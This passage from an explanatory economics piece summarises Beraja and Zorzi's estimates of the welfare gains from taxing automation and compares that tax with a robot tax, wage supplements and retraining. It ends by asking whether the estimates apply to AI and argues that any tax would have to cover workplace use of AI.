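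Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation would bring society as a whole a small gain, equivalent to a 0.20% rise in consumption. Workers in automated jobs would gain the equivalent of 0.80%, while other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. In the 2022 working-paper version, the estimate of the overall gain was 4%. Such a large change between versions suggests that their argument for slowing automation is more reliable than their estimate of how much it would help.

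Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also support a temporary tax on robots, but to reduce inequality. In their model, today's routine workers are too far into their careers to change occupation, so the government taxes robots until those workers retire. Younger people can choose other careers from the start. Beraja and Zorzi point out that in this kind of model the government gives up some efficiency to make incomes more equal, whereas in their own model slower automation improves both efficiency and equality.

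A government could instead let automation go ahead and support the workers who lose income. In principle this is better. If payments fully made up for workers' inability to borrow, Beraja and Zorzi would see no efficiency reason to slow automation, and society would get the higher output sooner and could share it. But the government would have to raise the money through taxes, which have costs of their own, and identify which workers had lost income because of automation.

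Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would do as much good as their tax only if they totalled about $20,000 for the average affected worker. For a million workers, that would be $20 billion. Existing American help for workers displaced by foreign trade has a far smaller budget than that. Retraining and similar schemes have a mixed record, and workers may earn little while they retrain. The best policy may therefore combine income support for people who have already lost their jobs with a modest tax to reduce the number who lose them at the same time.

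These estimates may not apply to AI if it automates work much faster than earlier machines did. Workers would then have less time to adjust, which strengthens the case for slowing automation, but a government would also have less time to pass a tax and start collecting it. The tax would have to apply to the use of AI in workplaces, because a pause in training new models would not stop companies from replacing workers with existing ones.
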